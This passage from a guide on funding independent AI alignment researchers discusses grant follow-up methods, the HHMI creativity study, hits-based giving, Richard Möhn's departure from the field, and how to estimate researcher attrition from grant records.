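All four cost little compared with the grant, and even the adviser adds only about 4%. The difficulty is finding people with the time. The LTFF paid out 327 grants in sixteen months. One hour of follow-up per grant would have taken its managers a combined 20 hours or so a month. Thirteen hours per grant would have taken about 266 hours a month, more than one and a half full-time jobs for a mostly part-time team.

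Final reports are easy to collect and compare, but they come too late to save the project, and grantees may be less candid because the next funder may read them. A fund can make honesty easier by asking what went wrong and promising not to count the answer against a later application, as long as it keeps that promise. Short updates to the public list of grants also help. For example, the LTFF once added a line to an old report saying that the recipient hadn't taken the money in the end.

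Mid-term calls give a funder the most information for the money. A researcher who is stuck in month three still has time to shrink or change the project, and may be relieved that somebody asked. A manager who isn't an expert in the topic can still ask what has changed since the application, who has read the work, and what the researcher would do with the next month if the current plan failed.

Staged payments protect a fund against someone who takes the money and does nothing. They do little harm if the second payment depends only on the person still working and having shown somebody a draft. If it depends on good results, a researcher has three months to produce them and will sensibly choose a project that can't fail. Staging payments also leaves people with less money in hand, and they may have to look for other work while waiting for a decision on the second payment. Staged payments make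 the most sense for large grants to people with no record and no references.

**An adviser** is the only one of the four who can replace some of the missing supervision. The LTFF did something similar in 2021 for the organisers of a forecasting tournament, who knew more about forecasting than existential risk. Asya Bergal asked someone who knew the existential risk community to check in with them regularly and introduce them to the right people. Filling one known gap takes much less time than advising on a whole project. The adviser shouldn't also decide on the next grant, because researchers will be slower to admit their doubts to someone who controls their income.

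For most small grants, a call in the middle and a short report at the end are probably enough. An adviser is worth paying for when the work is conceptual and nobody else has agreed to read it.

#### Looking again after two years

None of these methods shows whether anyone used the work later. To learn that, a fund could write down forecasts when it makes each grant and check them two years later. A manager might give a 70% chance that the researcher publishes a write-up within a year and a 20% chance that somebody outside the project builds on it within two. After 50 such grants, there should be about 35 write-ups. If only 25 have appeared, the managers were too optimistic. If 45 have, they may be turning down riskier projects that deserve money. The fund should keep the forecasts private until the check, so that nobody publishes something useless just to meet one.

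A fund that can't check every grant should choose some at random, since visible successes and public complaints are both misleading. Suppose a fund makes 60 grants a year averaging $43,000, picks 20, and pays two outside readers to spend four hours each on every grant picked. At $100 an hour, that costs $16,000, or about 0.6% of the $2.6 million it gave out. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested spending about 2% on outside evaluation. A fund that gives away $1 million a year would then have $60,000 to review three years of grants.

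The readers also need to be free to criticise the fund that pays them. One suggestion in the comments on Sempere's post was to pay $2,000 for any evaluation that enough forum readers voted for, whatever it concluded. The fund would then have no control over the verdict, but a harsh review of a popular fund, or a kind review of an unpopular one, might get fewer votes than it deserves.

### Evidence from the life sciences

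Checking on researchers too strictly can make their work less original. The best evidence comes from American biologists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; final version 2011) compared two ways of paying for similar research.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government funder, usually funded individual projects for three to five years. Reviewers wanted a lot of preliminary evidence, and failed projects were hard to renew. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, chose "people, not projects". It typically appointed scientists for five years and let them change topic. Its first review was lenient, and leading scientists gave detailed criticism. Scientists whose appointments were not renewed still received two more years of funding.

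In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the money on the third anyway. It worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. Capecchi thought his funding would have ended abruptly without strong results in time. Many other scientists must have ignored their reviewers and failed, but their cases are rarely reported.

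Azoulay and colleagues therefore looked at whole groups. They followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and compared them with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still depended on ordinary grants. HHMI picked people who were already doing very well, so a simple comparison would have been unfair. The researchers gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, then compared how much each group's output changed. After dropping people with no good match, they had 69 HHMI scientists and 348 others. By their preferred estimates, the HHMI scientists published:

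- 39% more papers overall;
- 55% more papers among the most-cited 5% in their field;
- 97% more among the most-cited 1%.

They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. If HHMI had simply been good at spotting future stars, its scientists should have had fewer flops. People who take more risks should have more flops as well as more hits. The HHMI scientists also moved further from their old topics.

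The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The data behind the 97% estimate are consistent with anything from about 23% to 215%. HHMI scientists also had more money, and they produced no more papers per dollar. Azoulay and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the selection panels recognised adventurous scientists before their published work showed it.

#### How far it applies to alignment grants

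Independent alignment researchers are in a very different position from the HHMI scientists, who had secure university posts, labs of typically 10 to 25 people, and an average of about 33 papers each already published. Azoulay and colleagues warned that the results might not hold for ordinary scientists. It is even less clear that they would hold for someone who recently finished an introductory course.

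The two groups' output showed no clear difference for the first three years after the appointments. It began to diverge only after four or five years, eight to ten times the length of a six-month grant. A funder who copied HHMI's tolerance but made its usual six-month grants would drop the checks without giving researchers the time that seems to have made them unnecessary.

The theory behind the study, by Gustavo Manso, combines tolerance of early failure with rewards for long-term success, and holds that timely feedback helps researchers explore without wasting time on bad ideas. HHMI scientists got criticism from some of the best people in their fields and met each other every year. Independent researchers usually lack both, so a fund that never calls them is copying only HHMI's hands-off approach, the cheapest part of the programme.

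HHMI dropped 15.5% of scientists after their first term, and their output in that term made little difference to the decision. It dropped 28% after the second term, when output mattered a lot. A fund could treat alignment researchers the same way, judging the first grant mainly on whether they worked seriously and responded to criticism, and later ones increasingly on results. Gleave did roughly this in 2021 when he renewed a grant and said he would expect more next time.

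The study is most relevant to people like Turner and John Wentworth, who had long records and received several grants in a row. For them, one award of two or three years would probably be better than a new application every twelve months. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished", and someone whose rent depends on a renewal in four months has little reason to believe that.

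### Hits-based giving

TAIF's managers expect most of their grants to return little or nothing, and hope that an occasional great success will pay for the rest. Funders call this hits-based giving. The defence is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose two funds each make twenty grants of $50,000:

- at the cautious fund, 14 succeed, and each is worth $80,000 to the world, for a total of $1.12 million;
- at the adventurous fund, one succeeds and is worth $4 million.

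The adventurous fund has a success rate of 5%, compared with 70% for the other fund, but has done more than three times as much good. If alignment research is like this, a fund that insists on a high success rate will reject the projects that matter most.

For the same reason, nobody can say whether Sempere's 48% or 65% is a good result. He found the lower figure disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader worried instead that so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. Another pointed out that a single grant could account for 99% of everything the 23 grants achieved, and could even be one that Sempere had put among the disappointments. He had no category for a success far beyond what anyone had expected. He agreed that leaving out the total value was one of the things he liked least about the review.

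A bad fund can also use hits-based giving to defend its record. Suppose 5% of a good fund's grants are hits and only 2% of a poor one's. Among the 23 or so grants that TAIF's starting money would cover, the good fund would have no hits about 31% of the time, and the poor fund about 63%. It would take a couple of hundred grants to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, and several more years to recognise the hits, but donors have to decide long before then.

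Until a fund has hits to show, it needs other evidence. It can say in advance what a great success from each grant would look like and how likely that is. It can also show that failures were informative, for instance by pointing to a grantee's published explanation of why a method didn't work. If half of the failed projects ended without any report, the problem is more likely to be careless selection or a lack of follow-up than bold choices.

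The argument also works less well for upskilling grants. A successful upskilling grant usually produces one more competent researcher, which is valuable but seldom makes up for nineteen people who learned little. A few recipients may turn out to be exceptional, but a fund that relies on this has to explain how it can recognise them before they have done any research. Otherwise it should expect most of its upskilling grants to work.

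Hits-based giving also spreads risk for the funder but not for the grantees. A fund might support twenty projects, while each researcher spends a year on one and may have given up a job to do it. A fund that expects nineteen out of twenty projects to fail should tell applicants so before they leave their jobs.

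## When the grant ends: renewal, a job or leaving the field

When their grants end, some independent researchers get a second grant or a job in alignment, and others leave the field. Richard Möhn left in March 2020 after four years and described how it happened in *I’m leaving AI alignment*. He blamed only himself and urged other people to stay.

### Möhn's four years

Möhn had a bachelor's degree in computer science when he became a research student at Kagoshima University in April 2016. He experimented with interrupting AI systems while they learned, and spent much of the year trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation. From April 2017 he supported himself with part-time work. He also began writing a program he hoped would persuade the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research, to hire him. In 2018 he applied to Ought and improved some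 of its software, but didn't get a job there either.

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, paid for nine months of Möhn's work between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn left his part-time job and settled on $5,000 a month, or about $45,000 in total. Out of this he had to pay for social insurance and save for gaps in his income. He read the main essays on the Alignment Forum, wrote up 23 possible projects and chose one about how a training method would cope with mistakes by the people overseeing it. For this project, he had to study the basics of machine learning for the third time.

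Möhn thought his results weren't obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue funding him. He applied to the LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund (now the Center on Long-Term Risk Fund), and both rejected him. He knew of no other promising funder, and no alignment organisation that would hire someone to work remotely from southern Japan. He published *I’m leaving AI alignment* on 12 March 2020, about two months after his funding ended.

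### Why one gap closes the rest

Möhn drew a diagram of what an independent researcher needs and how those needs depend on each other. Funding buys time for study and research, and study provides the knowledge to get results. Living near other researchers, or having the money to travel to them, leads to relationships, which also improve the results. When a reader asked how, Möhn listed feedback, joint work, mentoring, quick answers to technical questions, encouragement and access to a university's computers. Good results, and people who will vouch for the researcher, then bring in more funding.

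A lack of skills, contacts or money can keep a researcher from getting the other two. Möhn knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young alignment researchers, so his results came slowly. He lived far from other researchers, so few people could recommend him to a fund. Without a grant, he couldn't afford the time to fix either problem.

But researchers can also get time from savings, a part-time job or cheap housing, without having to show results first. Möhn said he could go back to part-time work, fill the gaps and try again, but after four years of doing what he thought he should, he didn't feel like it. He also liked being able to tell whether software worked, whereas he always doubted that his research was useful. He thought he would have carried on with more funding, especially with a collaborator, but a larger grant might not have removed the doubt.

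He kept revising his view of what he had done wrong:

- Two weeks after publishing, he thought his biggest mistake was trying to produce results and get hired from the start. He wished he had spent 2016 to 2018 studying machine learning.
- In December 2020 he thought that projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area. He might have done better with programming languages, which already interested him, than with machine learning, which had seemed more relevant to alignment.
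- In May 2021 he added that staying in one area would also have helped him build relationships with the researchers in it.

These explanations would have led to different choices in 2016, and one person's history can't show which was right. He wished for a mentor who would have noticed his weak grounding and told him to study, and such a mentor might have helped him choose.

One reader suggested a route that depends less on a mentor, which was to work as a machine-learning engineer somewhere else for a year or two before joining an AI safety team. The reader thought that, for most people, this would make little difference to their overall impact compared with joining straight from university. Möhn agreed and couldn't remember why he had dismissed the idea. Applying only to alignment organisations had also taken him a lot of time, up to a week for each application. After leaving, he considered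 spending three months preparing for machine-learning jobs. But the pandemic had begun and he disliked risking his income, so he took a software engineering job as soon as he could.

### The ways out, and when to start

The table uses the earlier example of a grant that runs from 4 January to 2 July 2027. The dates allow three months for a funder to decide and pay, and four and a half months for a programme, because applications for OpenAI's fellowship closed that long before it began. The three or four months for hiring are a guess.

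| Next step | What it usually takes | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Another grant | Something to show, and a person who has read it | By 2 April |
| A supervised programme | References, and work close to a mentor's subject | Mid-February |
| A job in alignment | Skills that match an opening, and often a move | March |
| A doctorate | Good grades and academic references | December 2026, before the grant begins |
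| Other paid work, with research on the side | A job that leaves some time and energy | April |
| Leaving | Notes and code that other people can use | June |

A second grant can be harder to get than the first. Adam Shimi, interviewed for *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* (2021), thought initial funding was easy to get but saw no plan for long-term funding outside the AI labs. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* includes a request to continue independent research among its borderline cases.

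Grantees can no longer renew a grant through the LTFF itself. EA Funds moved almost all applications to Lightcone Commons if the applicants allowed it, so former applicants should check whether an outdated version of their project is there. Grantees should also ask the manager who handled their grant for a reference soon, before the manager forgets the details.

EA Funds says the LTFF's successor, TAIF, aims to provide early-stage funding quickly and to tolerate failure. That should help someone whose first project failed, but it may be less help to someone who wants a fourth year on the same problem.

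Möhn also noticed a problem with asking applicants what they would do without the money, as funders tend to do. The question helps a funder avoid paying for work that would happen anyway. But the most resourceful applicants, who are probably the best people to fund, will always have a good alternative.

**A supervised programme** provides a mentor as well as an income, though not for long. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS (2026) and about 120 (5.5%) received offers. The programme lasted 12 weeks. According to MATS, fellows got a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and a dedicated research manager.

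MATS scored applicants for empirical research before mentors saw them. Research skills counted for half of the score, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS then multiplied the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in a subject neighbouring that of their chosen mentors, and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. A research score of 80 in a distant subject therefore counted as 48, less than a score of 50 in the mentor's own subject. Somebody who hopes to join such a programme should consider how close a solo project is to the work of the mentors they would choose.

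Other programmes last longer, such as the fellowship that the AI company Anthropic launched as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. But many fellows still have to find something else afterwards. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the profiles of more than 600 current and former members of nine fellowships and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship.

**A job in alignment.** In *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours says strong software engineers could apply for empirical research jobs straight away, even without a machine learning background. Location is a bigger obstacle for some. In *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel*, a 2024 survey of people in Australia and New Zealand, a lack of well-paid local jobs scored slightly higher as a barrier than a lack of mentorship.

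Experience in other fields doesn't make it easy to move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years in fields such as law, policy and technology, who called it the most complicated career change they had made. An independent researcher should apply to several employers before the grant runs out. Jay Bailey got a long way through Apollo Research's hiring process but didn't get the job, and the UK government's AI task force later hired him.

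The main difficulty in moving to a doctorate is timing. Many programmes, especially in the United States, take applications around December for the following autumn. A researcher who applies in December 2026 faces a gap of about two months between the end of the example grant and the start of the course. If they wait to see how the project goes and apply in December 2027, the gap is about 14 months. They also need referees who can judge their research, and someone who has worked alone for six months may have to rely on former lecturers.

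Some people go back to an ordinary job and do research in their spare time. One reader of Möhn's account mostly gave up on alignment around 2005 and later became a software engineer. In 2017 the reader decided they had something to contribute, and they have treated research as a hobby since. They thought their largest effect might be to keep the field active for others.

Unpaid leave or shorter hours are easier to arrange before resigning, so anyone with a good job should ask about them before accepting a grant. Shimi pointed out that stopping for a year can damage a previous career, and that in France it can be hard to rent a home without an employment contract.

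Linda Linsefors, who was then interviewing early-career researchers, suggested that Möhn could use part of his salary to support another researcher, and give that person feedback as well as money. Möhn liked the idea of helping someone who was where he had been four years earlier. But he didn't want to decide which proposals deserved funding, because he already doubted the usefulness of his own research.

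A rule set in advance for when to leave the field can stop someone from drifting for years. Bailey's rule was, roughly, to leave if he couldn't get an alignment job and two funders turned him down. Möhn would have left at about the same time under this rule.

The rule will also push out some good researchers. If two funders decide independently, an applicant with a 60% chance at each will fail at both 16% of the time, and an applicant with the LTFF's average chance at each will fail at both about 39% of the time. A person with savings could allow three attempts, and should ask after each refusal whether the reviewers doubted the project or ran out of money.

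People who leave should find somebody to take over anything that others use. Möhn maintained a calendar of alignment events until June 2020. By late 2021 nobody had contacted him about keeping it up to date.

### How many people leave

When Linsefors announced her interviews, she had only just started them and had no conclusions. She asked Möhn what difference more funding, productivity coaching or a collaborator would have made. She made what she called a wild guess that most people in his position would quit after a few years unless they got better support. She doesn't appear to have published the results.

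The 2021 interviews don't provide a rate either. The interviewer spoke to about 16 people, mostly running programmes or trying to enter the field, and said they were definitely not a random sample. JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that helps people enter the field, knew of applicants who got no feedback from the LTFF and wouldn't apply again. These applicants may have given up before anyone could count them as researchers.

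There seems to be no published attrition rate for independent alignment researchers. The closest figures cover people who had supervision. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* estimates how many fellows are still in the field and describes its result as very similar to MATS's, but the estimate was quick, made partly with AI tools, and used no formal definition of working in AI safety. It leaves retention after one, two and three years as a question for later research.

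The results of a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025 look even better but are less reliable. In the results table, about 95% of the 106 respondents worked at an AI safety organisation, but the accompanying text gives the share as 50 to 80% or more. The table also lists about 81% as working at a leading AI company, so unless there is an error, many people must be counted in both groups. MATS calls the survey an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to answer.

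The survey and the 80% figure could both be right. MATS reports 446 fellows over four years, and 123 people, or about 28%, answered the survey. If 95% of those who answered and about 74% of the others are still in the field, the overall share is 80%. A funder could learn more from short phone calls to 50 people who didn't answer than from another online survey.

Probably more than 20% of independent researchers leave the field. MATS picks a small share of its applicants and gives them mentors and contacts, whereas someone on a small grant may have neither. It would be risky to conclude that most independent researchers leave.

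#### Working out a rate from grant records

Anyone with a few weeks to spare could make a better estimate from the LTFF's public lists. The one for January 2022 to April 2023 has about 110 entries for people doing or studying alignment research. The steps are:

1. Merge the entries for people who received more than one grant.
2. For each person, pick the date three years after their first grant began.
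3. Look for their job, publications, forum posts and further grants in the year around that date.
4. Sort them into groups, with "unknown" as one of the groups.
5. Have a second person sort the same names without seeing the first person's answers, and compare.

Suppose there are 90 people after merging, and the check produces these results. The numbers are invented.

| Three years later | People |
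|---|---|
| Still independent | 15 |
| Employed in alignment | 35 |
| Doing a doctorate on alignment | 10 |
| Working on something else | 18 |
| Unknown | 12 |

If attrition means giving up independent work, the rate is 70% (63 of the 90), or 83% if those whose outcomes are unknown have also left. If it means leaving the field, the rate is between 20% and 33%. A funder who pays for independent work as a way into a job, as Adam Gleave preferred, would count the 35 employed people as successes, while someone who wants more independent thinkers would count them as losses.

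The compiler of the fellowship data estimated that about 4.5% of fellows, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. People who move from alignment to making models more capable should be counted separately from those who leave the field, because their new work may add to the problem they were once paid to solve.

The lists would bias the result in several ways:

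- They leave out people whom the fund rejected. Möhn would be missing, because his money came from Christiano.
- They also leave out grantees who asked for no public entry. If these people wanted privacy because they were unsure about the work, they may have left more often than the rest.
- People who stay in the field leave more traces online, so many of the unknowns have probably left, though some may post under pseudonyms.
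- People who started in 2022 may have left because funders later ran short, which says little about anyone funded in 2026.
- Some people return. A check in 2010 would have counted Möhn's reader as gone for good. Möhn himself helped to run AI Safety Camp's admissions from October 2020, seven months after he announced that he was leaving.

Newer grantees have had less time to leave the field, so including them in a single overall rate understates how many people leave. Researchers can correct for this by calculating a separate rate for each year, using only the people they can follow for that whole year. For example, if 9 of 90 people leave in their first year, 6 of the 60 followed through a second year, and 6 of the 30 followed through a third, the share still in the field after three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, so about 35% have left. Dividing all 21 leavers by the original 90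 gives only 23%.

### Whether the reasons have changed

Recent accounts mention strain and burnout more than Möhn did. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) is by someone who spent that summer at Constellation, a San Francisco Bay Area office where people from many AI safety organisations work. Another resident arrived with good connections, fairly sure they would make a major life change to join the field. They burned out quickly, went back towards a more conventional career and gave up some of the AI safety work they were already doing.

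Workload didn't seem to explain it. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and in the Bay Area the subject came up at lunch, at home and at parties. A senior programme manager thought the high moral stakes made it harder to stop working, because there was always another reason to continue. Möhn had the opposite problem, living too far from others who did this work. A researcher moving to a hub to escape isolation might therefore want to live with people who do something else.

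The same account cites a survey of around 80 people in AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Of these, 59% reported burnout, 68% had trouble switching off from work, and 45% (about 36 people) had considered cutting back or leaving. The survey results don't include how many left. Respondents chose to take part, and people under strain may have been more likely to answer a survey about it.

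Money and mentorship still come up as reasons for leaving. *The Leaky AI Safety Pipeline* mentions friends who gave up on research in recent years and blamed a lack of mentors, as Möhn partly did in 2020. A commenter on the 2026 account tentatively compared the early AI safety workforce to early-career academia, where people move from one short contract to the next, and suspected that this drives many of them out. The comparison fits the experience of fellows who go from one programme to another, and it is close to what Shimi described in 2021.

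It is hard to tell whether the reasons have changed, because the two people's circumstances could explain the difference. Möhn was a beginner living far away, while the resident was well connected and surrounded by colleagues. The field had also grown a great deal by 2026, with more programmes to apply to and more organisations that could hire. Someone with Möhn's record might now find a remote fellowship, but with acceptance rates like those at MATS, most applicants would still need another plan.
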